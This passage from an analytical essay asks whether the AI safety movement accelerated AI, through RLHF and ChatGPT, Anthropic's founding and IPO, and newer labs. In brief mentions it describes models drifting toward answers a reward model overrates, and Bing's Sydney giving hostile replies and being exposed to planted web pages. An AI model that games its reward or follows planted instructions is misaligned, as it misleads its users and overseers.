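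In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, p_old is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, since the reward model only approximates what people like.

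All this is cheap compared with building the original model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Any company that already had a large language model and could pay a few dozen contractors could afford it.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to at the time thought it impractical because the judgements were so expensive to collect. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. A simulated figure learned to do backflips from only about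 900 human choices between pairs of attempts.

A first trial of RLHF on language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it had the method working on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and in 2020 the team used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Christiano recalls that it seemed ready for use in products by then. He left at the start of 2021. His colleague Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply the method commercially, which produced InstructGPT.

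ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was working on it in 2021. He had invented the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used and had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety problems. According to *What just happened?*, he presented WebGPT as alignment research, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and this attracted several researchers who had joined OpenAI to work on alignment. The web browsing was unreliable, but ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

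Two other labs were building similar assistants. Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a language model that its researchers wanted to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and they soon began training such models with RLHF. At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that his team trained with RLHF and described in 2022. Both companies presented this work as alignment research. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no existing assistant to make safer and had to invent one first.

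### What the launch set off

ChatGPT was free and ran in a web browser. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. That month Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. In early February Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, and a day later Microsoft introduced one in its search engine, Bing.

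Google already had the technology. It had shown LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, and in June 2022 one of its engineers publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. But before ChatGPT came out, Google had let the public try LaMDA only in limited tests, and Anthropic had chosen not to release its own assistant, Claude.

Ngo calls ChatGPT's launch "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI", and this is widely accepted. People disagree about how much of the effect came from RLHF, and whether others would soon have developed RLHF without the safety researchers.

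### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He described RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could make progress on harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI system on tasks that people cannot judge. Several proposals for such supervision use the same components as RLHF, including one in which AI systems debate each other before a human judge. He also thought RLHF had added little revenue so far, because "imitation learning works nearly as well". As RLHF became more valuable, he thought, somebody was increasingly certain to develop it. He compared avoiding the work just to keep AI less useful to opposing a simpler tax code so that voters would hate taxes more.

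Oliver Habryka replied that he was "very confused" by this, since RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said that in the year and a half between the two releases (actually two and a half years, which helps his argument), no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it, though he admitted he might be misremembering.

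He also accused RLHF's defenders of contradicting themselves. They had justified the work by saying it might not happen without them, but after ChatGPT they said somebody would have done it anyway.

Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that the benefit came from having it sooner. This is consistent, but if safety researchers gained a year or two, so did the people building products, and he has to show that the early start was worth more to safety. He conceded that he had expected more advanced methods, such as debate, to start working on models of moderate size, and had been wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research did not work well even on GPT-3. He wrote that researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He considered this the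 best argument against the value of his work.

It is less clear whether he should have known this in advance. In the comments under *What just happened?*, readers pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of the labs, had praised the 2020 paper on summarisation when it came out. He was impressed that the team had foreseen that the method would break down if a model was optimised too hard for the reward, and had then measured how badly it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

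### Whether imitation would have been enough

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo counters with OpenAI's report that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. He says this GPT-3 had already received supervised fine-tuning. If so, RLHF would have made up for a hundredfold difference in size even against a model trained by imitation, and Christiano's claim would be very hard to defend.

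But Ngo appears to have misread the chart he cites. Its baseline is a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, and it rates every model by how often contractors preferred its answers to the baseline's. Ouyang and colleagues' claim about the small InstructGPT compares it with plain GPT-3, and they say the claim still holds when GPT-3's prompt includes a few worked examples. The result shows that users benefit more from training on human examples and preferences together than from a hundredfold increase in size. It does not show how much RLHF adds to training on examples alone.

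A better test compares models of the same size. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to its supervised counterpart about 73% of the time, and to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. RLHF clearly improved on supervised training, but contractors still chose the supervised model's answer in more than a quarter of comparisons, and OpenAI could have paid for more than the 13,000 examples used to train it. These percentages are rough. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to well-prompted GPT-3 only 71% of the time, which would put prompting slightly ahead of supervised training, although the researchers rank it behind.

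Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI testing organisation METR, objected that even these results probably overstate the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this by hiring a second group who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the original 40 contractors. But the second group came from the same suppliers and were also paid judges rather than customers, so her objection still partly holds.

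Companies may care more about a chatbot's worst answers than its average ones. Habryka argued that imitation gives developers less control, particularly over controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. The InstructGPT results give his argument little support. The supervised model, which was trained by imitation, was the least toxic of those OpenAI tested, possibly because its answers were very short. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, because OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness in training and left refusals for later.

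Habryka found better evidence in the chatbot, internally named Sydney, that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. It soon became notorious for hostile and unstable replies. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product, and Ngo makes the same argument from Sydney.

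But the argument rests on Branwen's guess, and Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which he had not seen LaMDA or one of OpenAI's earlier models do, though neither had gone through reinforcement learning. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it, and offered to bet that more supervised training would not fix the problem.

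Demis Hassabis's testimony also seems to favour Habryka. He had expected Sparrow to fail because the method looked too easy, but afterwards said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." However, he was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks", which had been trained with neither RLHF nor examples of good conversation. LaMDA had learned from good conversations, and it persuaded an engineer that it was conscious. That supports Christiano's view that imitation can produce good conversation. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA may support Habryka's view that a large company would not trust the result, though Google also had a profitable search business to protect.

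The most direct comparison would be between two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests that showed a real but modest difference. One commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with the older model, found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data. The older model also depended partly on human feedback, since people had rated the answers it imitated.

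### The interface, the price and the underlying model

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the timing whether people were responding to RLHF or to the free chat page. Christiano thought the page was the main reason. Earlier models had mainly reached developers, and the public did not know how good they had become. Others in the discussion agreed that a free and convenient chat window explained most of the excitement. One user of the older models disagreed, saying that OpenAI's developer website had been about as convenient and that he was struck instead by ChatGPT's longer memory.

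ChatGPT also used a better underlying model, GPT-3.5, which Christiano considered significantly more capable than GPT-3. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker. Habryka considered the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 less important than Christiano did, but he guessed that the earlier jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than ChatGPT's launch did.

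These causes depended on one another, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. A free chat page running plain GPT-3 would have frustrated people who wanted a story about a frog, and the best-trained model would have changed little if only developers had used it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, but this was a guess, and the comparison with the supervised model suggests that it is too high. A ChatGPT trained by imitation would probably still have amazed people. It might have embarrassed OpenAI more often, but OpenAI had less of a reputation to protect than Google and might have released it anyway.

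The InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, is a problem for his argument. It says that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective for OpenAI's customers than training larger ones. OpenAI published it eight months before ChatGPT. Anyone who read it had good reason to think that RLHF would matter commercially, even if imitation had contributed much of the improvement.

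### Who else would have built it

Christiano credited ChatGPT to Schulman's team. He argued that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and would have built RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was helping to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

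Even if Christiano is right about himself, the movement as a whole may still have sped up AI development. Ngo points out that the people most likely to have built a ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't were also alignment researchers, at DeepMind and Anthropic, and they could use the same excuse. The movement's effect therefore depends on what would have happened without any of these researchers.

Researchers outside OpenAI had many of the ingredients for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing, some of it older than OpenAI's 2017 paper. By 2021, researchers at Google and in a large academic collaboration were also training language models to follow instructions, using existing collections of language tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each collection, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models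 almost 80% of the time. The collections consisted largely of questions with definite answers, whereas more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Correcting this mismatch would have required money and better examples, but no new theory.

Since ChatGPT's release, other researchers have simplified RLHF. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three techniques, the earliest from 2023, for training on human preferences without a separately trained reward model. But these techniques built on RLHF, so they do not show that anyone else was about to invent it. Hassabis's surprise that Sparrow worked suggests that some very capable people were not trying to.

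Without the movement, RLHF for chatbots would probably have arrived a year or more later. A popular chatbot would have been delayed less, because a company could have launched one trained by imitation instead. Google had such a model from 2021, and any company with a model as good as GPT-3.5 could have made one cheaply.

### The $10 billion guess

Habryka's best-known claim in the exchange is that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities research. He meant spending across the industry, much of it inside Google, although the figure matches the reported size of Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI. Christiano called this unreasonable. He suspected that if Habryka gave similar credit to every other important cause, such as Google's decisions, the release of GPT-3 and the existence of OpenAI itself, the total would be many times the amount there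 was to explain.

Habryka then set out his reasoning:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion.
2. It can vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. This leaves $50–125 billion for products to explain.
3. An effect of $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount, which is reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

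None of these inputs was measured. Another commenter thought the totals were far too high and suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. If that were the total for the whole industry, the same calculation would give only $1–2.5 billion for ChatGPT.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first appeared. Once Christiano saw how much spending Habryka was counting, he was willing to accept $10 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He estimated that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and so counted three to five times as much.

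Simple arithmetic gives similar results. If progress rises in proportion to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year brings progress forward by 7 to 18 days. Multiplying that by three to five gives roughly 3 to 13 weeks. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about where the money went. Habryka's view on that looks more plausible now than it did in early 2023, because much of the investment has gone into data centres for the largest models.

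Both estimates may still be too low, because investment in 2023 funded products that later attracted more investment. Christiano suggested asking instead how much sooner the investment came because of ChatGPT. He expected the public to discover what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 at the latest. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most three and a half months, and AGI by less, because extra money cannot immediately produce more chips or trained researchers. RLHF accounts for only part of this effect.

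Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks of acceleration. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were fully committed. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, so the two might support a slowdown. Habryka was right about the competitive pressure, at least in the short run. Google had kept LaMDA from general release for more than 18 months, but announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

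## Anthropic and other companies founded over safety disagreements

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public in the largest offering in history. Anthropic is more clearly part of the AI safety movement than any other lab, because leading safety researchers from OpenAI helped found it and some of the movement's richest donors paid for its first models.

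### Why they left

The usual explanation, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) repeats, is that the founders did not think OpenAI under Sam Altman was on a path to develop AI safely. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gives a more personal account, in which Altman settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting colleagues who objected believe they had a say. Several of them complained to individual board members, and Amodei and his sister Daniela described Altman's behaviour to people around them as "gaslighting". Hao thinks Amodei also wanted more control over AI himself. Amodei has denied that he left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to keep arguing with somebody else's vision.

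Paul Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time as Amodei's group and founded a small non-profit research centre that trained no frontier models. Amodei's group started a competitor instead, partly because of its own research. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had co-written the scaling laws paper, and they expected each generation of models to cost far more than the last. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that "if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock". The founders saw the rising costs as a reason to start soon, though other worried researchers might have seen them as a reason to stay out.

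### The first $704 million

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from FTX and his other businesses. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

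Without these investors, Anthropic would probably have started smaller. Cohere, a language model company founded by former Google researchers, raised about $165 million in two rounds between September 2021 and February 2022, mostly from ordinary venture capitalists. Amodei's team had just built GPT-3 and might have raised more than that, but very unlikely as much as $704 million. Tallinn's argument about displacing money from careless investors is also weaker here than for DeepMind, because this time he led the round.

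The advantage lasted about two years. After ChatGPT, large companies were eager to fund language models, and Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, so the first two rounds were 0.5 per cent of that. The movement's donors mattered because they funded Anthropic early, when it needed to train a model good enough to attract other investors.

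### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founders argued that some dangers appear only in the strongest models, so safety researchers need a company that can build those models. If that company also sold good products, they argued, its rivals would have to match its safety practices to keep customers and staff. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The founders also argued that lawmakers would listen to people who had worked on the technology.

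In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, defended the idea of a "successful, careful AI lab" in an exchange on LessWrong. His critic objected that such a lab has to attract investors and talented staff, which is hard while loudly calling for AI to slow down. The critic concluded that the lab would oppose any law that would hold it back much. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, because large companies in other industries have often supported rules that slowed everyone down. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, though Anthropic gave up little by making it unless its rivals agreed.

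The argument also leaves open how close to the frontier a careful lab has to be. A lab that only wants to study strong models could stay a year behind, but one that wants customers and the influence they bring has to match each rival's best model, and then its rivals have to respond.

### Whether Anthropic promised to hold back

In March 2023 Anthropic published its strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company wrote that it generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and said it had begun offering its assistant, Claude, now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller.

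None of these statements is a promise to stay behind competitors. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the clearest statement is about publishing methods, which a company can keep secret while selling the strongest model in the world.

People close to Anthropic had understood its commitment to be firmer. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Readers of LessWrong protested that Anthropic had said it would not do this. Gwern Branwen reported that Moskovitz, one of the first investors, had heard from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. This report is second-hand, and "meaningfully" is vague enough to allow a model slightly better than one a year old. But several people seem to have had the same impression, which makes a misunderstanding less likely.

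Anthropic made a different case to investors outside the movement. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch described a leaked Anthropic presentation to investors. The company planned to build a model, provisionally called "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

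Anthropic probably broke no written commitment when it released Claude 3, but its statements to investors are hard to reconcile with what its supporters in the movement believed. It benefited from both. Engineers who would not have joined an ordinary AI company could join Anthropic on the understanding that it would follow the leading companies, and investors could buy shares knowing that it planned to be among the leaders.

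### The Claude that stayed in the laboratory

The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint is its decision in 2022 to use the first version of Claude, trained that spring, for safety research instead of releasing it. The public got access only in March 2023, after ChatGPT. Ngo criticizes the company harshly in *What just happened?* but gives it credit for this decision. By waiting, Anthropic gave up its chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which OpenAI did instead.

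Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that word spread inside OpenAI in November 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders decided to release their own first. If that is right, Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's release even though it had not released Claude. Soviet physicists had similarly reacted to the American atomic bomb project, which published nothing.

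Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private does not offset any pressure the company put on OpenAI. Any such pressure would have been an effect of Anthropic's existence, while keeping Claude private only avoided a harm that no other company could have done at that moment, since without Anthropic there would have been no Claude to hold back.

Karnofsky's critic guessed that over about nine months Anthropic had brought forward the arrival of advanced AI by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a close competitor. He thought Google had not been a serious competitor in that period. He expected the effect to compound as more money and talent arrived sooner.

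Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. Research would have continued while ChatGPT waited, and existing labs had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 appeared. He also could not see how the effect would compound. If each event in a series that would have happened anyway comes three months early, the last one does too.

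Karnofsky is more convincing on this point. Three to five months is a plausible estimate for the products, but too high for AGI. It may be too high even for the products, since the critic had no evidence about when OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-4. But Karnofsky also conceded that he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, and that he became less negative about careful labs only after ChatGPT, when one more competitor could add less to a race that had already started. By that reasoning, Anthropic could have done the most harm in its first two years, when the movement's donors were funding it.

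### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic no longer claims to be behind. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei spoke of the talent that had "enabled us to build the most capable AI systems" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thinks that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the summer.

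Anthropic has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, Business Today reports. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, including those its banks had an option to buy, raising about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to sell about $26 billion more to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The seven founders sold about $2 billion of their own shares.

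In 2023 Anthropic did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down by itself, because it thinks a slowdown works only across the whole industry. He also concludes that its main business plan is to "close the loop", which means using its AI to build better AI. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company admits that, if it succeeds, new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

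Yet on the day of the listing Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", to take as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. The promise and the prospectus can both be true, because Anthropic will decide for itself when it is confident. Its ownership makes the promise more believable in one way, because public shareholders can't force the founders to hurry. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that these shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. It would also be hard for anyone else to make the founders wait, because the founders and employees together can, according to Mowshowitz, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that Anthropic set up to protect its mission.

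### The critics and the defence

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp (a research programme for newcomers to the field), published the fullest case against Anthropic. He argues that its founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, first by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then by starting a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities. He thinks each step shortened timelines so much that nothing they did later could make up for it.

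He also sees a cycle in which founders who distrust the existing lab persuade people worried about safety to fund and staff a new one. The new lab comes to depend on a large technology company for money and chips, its supporters lose faith, and the next group of founders leaves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all fit this description reasonably well, although DeepMind had no earlier lab to distrust. Ellen observes that by 2025 the people joining Anthropic's board were known for building large businesses, and that its one more or less independent safety expert had left.

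Ellen presents his case as a deliberately one-sided reply to Anthropic's defenders. It is much stronger on GPT-3 than on Anthropic. He admits that none of the early Claude models was a major advance on the state of the art. His examples are a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT could then, and an assistant released in October 2024 that could operate a web browser. The assistant worked poorly. He calls Anthropic less reckless than OpenAI but says that "less reckless is still reckless". That may be a fair moral judgement, but it does not show that Anthropic shortened timelines by as much as GPT-3 did.

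Ngo criticises the founders' record, arguing that Amodei's racing at OpenAI did a lot to create the problem Amodei now says Anthropic exists to solve. He finds the company oddly silent about this, and adds that its staff justify their work differently at different times, sometimes as alignment research and sometimes as a way to beat OpenAI or China. Amodei's record is a good reason to distrust his judgement about races, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic makes things worse today. A person who helped cause a race may still be right that someone careful should be near the front of it.

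Ngo also argued that an AI system that can do alignment research can do capabilities research too, so Anthropic's efforts to automate alignment research would speed up capabilities research. This point has become more important now that Anthropic tells investors its future depends on having AI build AI.

One defender of Anthropic, in a discussion with Ellen, accepted that the company's leaders had sped up AI development significantly. He still preferred this to a world in which other companies developed large language models a few years later and none of their leaders cared about the danger.

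When Anthropic was founded in 2021, DeepMind and OpenAI were already ahead. Both had safety teams, and OpenAI's had included Anthropic's founders. To justify the split, its defenders need to show that a field with Anthropic, DeepMind and a less cautious OpenAI is better than one with DeepMind and an OpenAI that still employed Amodei's group. The group had lost its arguments with Altman over GPT-3 and might have kept losing them if it had stayed. But staff support for Altman decided OpenAI's board fight in November 2023, and many of the people most likely to have supported the directors had left three years earlier. The directors asked Amodei to replace Altman and merge the two companies, and he declined.

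### Evidence that rivals changed speed

Anthropic could have joined the race without changing how fast other companies moved. To show that it did affect their pace, a critic would need evidence from inside those companies, such as an email showing that one of them changed a launch date or a budget because of something Anthropic was about to do. The Atlantic's report about November 2022 comes closest to such evidence. The Musk trial revealed a great deal about how OpenAI reacted to DeepMind in OpenAI's early years, and a similar case might reveal how other companies reacted to Anthropic.

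Release dates are weaker evidence. OpenAI launched Operator, its browser assistant, three months after Anthropic released a similar tool. OpenAI can't have built the whole product in three months, so Anthropic's release may have hurried the launch, or the two companies may have had the same idea independently. To tell which, one would have to compare many such pairs of releases and check whether OpenAI and Google also moved faster in areas where Anthropic had no product. Evidence of the opposite effect, such as a rival delaying a model because Anthropic had delayed one, would be just as useful. In 2022, however, OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back Claude.

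When all the chips are sold, one more buyer takes them from somebody else, so total progress need not increase. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's company xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Musk could have used those chips to train his own models, so in the short run the deal moves computing from one lab to another.

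Over several years the effect is different, because chip makers and data centre builders expand to meet the orders they expect. Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing come to more than $450 billion by 2030 and about as much again by 2045, according to Business Today. The industry would very likely build less without them. Some of Anthropic's customers, though nobody has worked out how many, would have gone to OpenAI or Google instead, and those companies would have ordered more chips to serve them. But if even a tenth of the commitments up to 2030 add to what the industry would otherwise have spent, that is $45 billion, over sixty times what the movement's donors and their co-investors put into the first two rounds.

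### Safe Superintelligence

The cycle that Ellen describes continued after Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to remove Altman. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher. They said the company would sell nothing until it had built its one product, a safe superintelligence. They meant this to protect its work from the commercial pressure that had changed OpenAI.

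The plan did not involve customers, but the founders still wrote that they would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They raised $1 billion in September 2024, when they had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. The investors were mostly conventional venture capital firms, so Sutskever, unlike Amodei, did not need the safety movement's money.

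In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross. That November Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, because superintelligence could take longer to build than he had expected and because he now saw value in the public seeing powerful AI before it was finished. The company still had no product. Because it publishes almost nothing, outsiders can't tell how far its research has progressed, and it puts less visible pressure on rivals than Anthropic does. But $3 billion spent in secret on superintelligence could still speed up AI if the research succeeds.

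### xAI and Thinking Machines

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every lab for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Soon afterwards he said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He argued that a system that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. Few safety researchers found this persuasive, since an AI could find people interesting and still harm them. Ngo has become more sympathetic to the slogan because he thinks the other labs have used "safety" as cover for imposing political views on their models.

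There is little sign that safety concerns shaped xAI's conduct. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 graphics chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that other labs usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Musk's long-standing fear of AI and his defeat at OpenAI were each reason enough to start a competitor, and signing the pause letter did not slow his own company.

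Safety was not the founding motive of Thinking Machines, though it is often grouped with these companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced it in February 2025 with several former colleagues, including John Schulman. They said they wanted to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's needs. They promised to prevent misuse and share alignment research, as most labs do, but did not present the company as a response to danger at other labs. Murati had come to doubt Altman's honesty, but when she resigned from OpenAI she said only that she wanted time to explore. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025, and its first product was a service for adjusting existing models. The safety movement can hardly be responsible for the company, except through OpenAI's earlier growth.

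### New competitors and divided teams

A split can slow the lab that loses people. OpenAI took 15 months to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but almost three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, during which it lost much of the team that had built GPT-3. The second step was also larger and more expensive, so the departures may explain only part of the difference. Anthropic meanwhile had to rebuild tools that its founders had left behind. For a year or two, the main effect of the split may have been duplicated work.

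Anthropic at first divided existing talent among more companies, but it became an additional competitor once it could hire people and raise money that would never have gone to OpenAI. WGCU describes the two companies as neck and neck since Claude's launch. xAI added competition almost immediately. It took researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, but Musk's money and his speed at building data centres were new. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have so far mostly divided existing talent. Thinking Machines lost several of its founders within a year, and some of them returned to OpenAI.

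The movement is therefore most responsible for the split that had the largest effect, the one that created Anthropic. Its donors supplied most of Anthropic's money before ordinary investors were ready to supply as much, and people who shared its worries staffed the company. There is a strong case that Anthropic intensified the race between AI companies. The case that it sped up AI development is weaker, because OpenAI and Google would have kept building larger models anyway, and the best-documented instance of pressure from Anthropic hastened a launch by at most a few months.

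## Career advice that sent safety-minded people to frontier labs

For years the AI safety movement helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic recruit staff. Landau-Taylor writes that effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at EA Global, the community's main conference series, from 2015 until 2022, when prominent people began to criticise the labs in public. After that the practice was contentious but never quite stopped. He claims that this pipeline found, inspired and sometimes trained "a substantial fraction of the top research talent" at the labs. He is hostile to the movement and gives no figures to support this claim.

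80,000 Hours publishes career guides, advises people one to one, and runs a job board that has listed posts at all three labs. Training programmes also bring people into the field. The best known, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It prepares people for safety research in general, but the labs' safety teams are obvious places to apply.

In mid-2024, a critic of the 80,000 Hours job board counted 33 Anthropic openings on it. The count shows that 80,000 Hours was willing to advertise these jobs, but not how many readers got them or would have found them without the board.

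### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours published the first version of its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* in 2023. The guide warned that some roles could do substantial harm, but said that many had a high potential to reduce risk. It counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as an advantage. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that some of the jobs 80,000 Hours listed looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about how the companies had behaved. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied in February 2024 that working in a lab could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs.

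That spring several senior safety researchers left OpenAI. The company had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly never got it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. It also emerged that OpenAI had used departing employees' shares to pressure them into agreeing never to criticise it. 80,000 Hours responded by removing its listings for OpenAI jobs that had only a loose connection to safety, and kept those in information security and direct safety research.

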